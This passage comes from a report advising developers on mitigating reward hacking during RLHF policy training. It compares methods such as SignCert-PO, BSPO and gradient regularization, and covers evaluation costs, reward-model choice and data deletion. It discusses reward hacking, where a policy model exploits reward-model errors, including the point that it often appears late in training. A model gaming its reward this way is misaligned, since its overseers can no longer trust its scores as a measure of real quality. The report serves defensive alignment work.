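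A developer needs surprisingly few judgements to choose between settings that differ a lot. Suppose two policies have win rates near 50%, and judges assess n answers from each. The measured difference then has a standard error of about √(0.5/n). For a true difference D to be twice as large as this error, the developer needs

n ≈ 2/D²

Detecting a difference of 40 points, like the one between q = 0.1 and q = 0.4 for Pythia 1B, takes about 13 answers per policy. Detecting a difference of 10 points takes 200, and one of 3 points takes about 2,200. If careless judges pick the wrong answer at random in 20% of cases, a true difference of 10 points appears as 6, and the developer needs about 560 answers per policy instead of 200.

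Comparing six settings with 200 judgements each takes 1,200 judgements, about 1% of the number of pairs (116,000) used to train the reward model. A team that cannot afford a new preference dataset may well be able to afford these judgements.

Language models can supply many of these judgements, but their cost also adds up when there are many checkpoints. The official version of MindEval, the counselling benchmark, uses one Claude model to play the patient and another to grade the conversation. Baldo and colleagues replaced both with GLM 5.2 to save money. Win rates also depend on the judge. The Pythia 1B policy from SignCert-PO had a win rate of 78.5% with GPT-4.1 nano as judge and 43.7% with Gemma 3, although it scored well above ordinary GRPO with both. A developer can therefore compare settings under one judge, but should not compare win rates from different judges.

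Public benchmarks for reward models can't replace this evaluation. Liu and colleagues found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on other benchmarks did not consistently rise.

### A laboratory with its own data

A lab that owns its preference data should first improve the reward model. Adding more preference pairs can help as much as the best remedy applied after the reward model is trained, and it benefits every later run that uses the model. The lab can check its existing data for wrong labels, then spend its labelling budget on careful comparisons of the current policy's answers.

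A team can add SignCert-PO with almost no extra computation, but it should also try ordinary GRPO, which did better for Pythia 1B with the largest dataset.

OCRM makes sense if training still collapses after that. A laboratory that already uses SignCert-PO has little reason to add OCRM, since the combination did little better than SignCert-PO alone. AdvPO is harder to justify, because it was slower and less effective than SignCert-PO. BSPO is worth trying if the policy's bad answers contain odd wording, which its token predictor is designed to detect.

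### A team with a downloaded reward model

A team that downloads its reward model can also replace it, and this may help more than any remedy. According to Liu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the first Skywork series averaged 69.1 on the seven benchmarks, while its successor of the same size averaged 85.8 and takes no longer to score an answer. A model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2, ahead of the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. At two bytes per parameter, the 1.7-billion-parameter model needs 3.4 gigabytes of memory and the 70-billion-parameter model needs 140. Good benchmark results do not guarantee a good policy, so the team should still run a trial.

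An ensemble can't detect errors that its members share, which makes combining public reward models less useful. Of the 20 best models on RewardBench in 2025, 16 shared a base model or had been trained on very similar data, so they probably share many errors too.

After choosing a reward model, the team can start with ordinary training at several KL penalty strengths and check answer quality regularly. These checks let it stop before quality declines, which may work almost as well as SignCert-PO.

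If the decline comes too early, SignCert-PO and gradient regularization both need few enough resources to try. The Skywork models suit SignCert-PO because they are Bradley-Terry models with a single output, and the published weights include the head. Gradient regularization is better for a team short of memory, since SignCert-PO still needs the KL penalty. Published win rates do not show which method works better.

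### A customer who receives only scores

For a customer of a scoring service, the number of requests may matter more than the computing time. A run like the one with Pythia 1B needs about 512,000 scores, and six trial runs need about 3 million. Shorter trials would save money but could miss reward hacking, which often appears late in training.

Gradient regularization is a good first choice here because it needs no extra requests and usually outperformed the KL penalty. A tuned KL penalty is the simpler fallback.

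PAR needs the score of at least one reference answer per prompt. With eight answers per prompt, one reference raises the number of requests from eight to nine. The customer also has to check the scale of the scores. In an example on Skywork AI's code page, a reward model scores a correct answer to an arithmetic question 23.0 and an incorrect one about 3.6. If the incorrect answer were the reference, PAR would give answers with scores of 20 and 23 almost the same reward, above 0.9999999 in both cases, and the policy would learn nothing from the difference between them. Using better reference answers or dividing all scores by a constant would solve this.

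Length calibration costs almost nothing, but the customer should first check whether the reward model gives longer answers to the same prompt higher scores. If the policy develops recurring faults that a reader can recognise, a separate judge model can penalise them. This requires running a second model but doesn't require access to the reward model.

A provider may also change its reward model without notice. The customer can detect this by scoring a fixed set of answers at regular intervals. Small differences are normal. In the Skywork example, the correct answer's score changed from 23.0 to 23.125 when the model ran on different software. A larger change would mean earlier settings may no longer be suitable.

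### An owner who must delete the data

What an owner can do depends on how much of the data has to go. If one person asks for their conversations to be erased, the owner can retrain the reward model on the rest and compute a new M. If the owner is allowed to keep the existing reward model, it can also correct M directly. Removing an answer with feature vector h changes the inverse of M to

M⁻¹ + M⁻¹h hᵀM⁻¹ / (1 − hᵀM⁻¹h)

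With 2,048 features, this takes a few million multiplications, far fewer than a new pass through the data would need. The owner has to compute h before deleting the text. The correction removes the answer from M but not the answer's influence on the reward model's weights, so it does not settle whether the owner may keep those weights.

If all the data must be deleted by a fixed date, the owner should finish everything that depends on it before then, including correcting labels and training the final reward model. OCRM is a poor fit because it needs the pairs until the end of policy training. The owner could keep M or BSPO's token predictor after the deadline, but both can reveal something about the deleted text, so keeping them may defeat the purpose of the deletion.

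SignCert-PO avoids that problem, and it did well enough against AdvPO that most owners would lose little by deleting M along with the data. But BSPO clearly won with Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, which is a reason to test the token predictor before giving it up.

The owner also needs evaluation data that can be kept after the deletion. If the only trusted comparisons are in the data that must be deleted, nobody can later check whether a new policy is better or choose the settings for SignCert-PO. A few hundred prompts written for evaluation, with judgements from people who have agreed to long-term storage, would avoid this problem.
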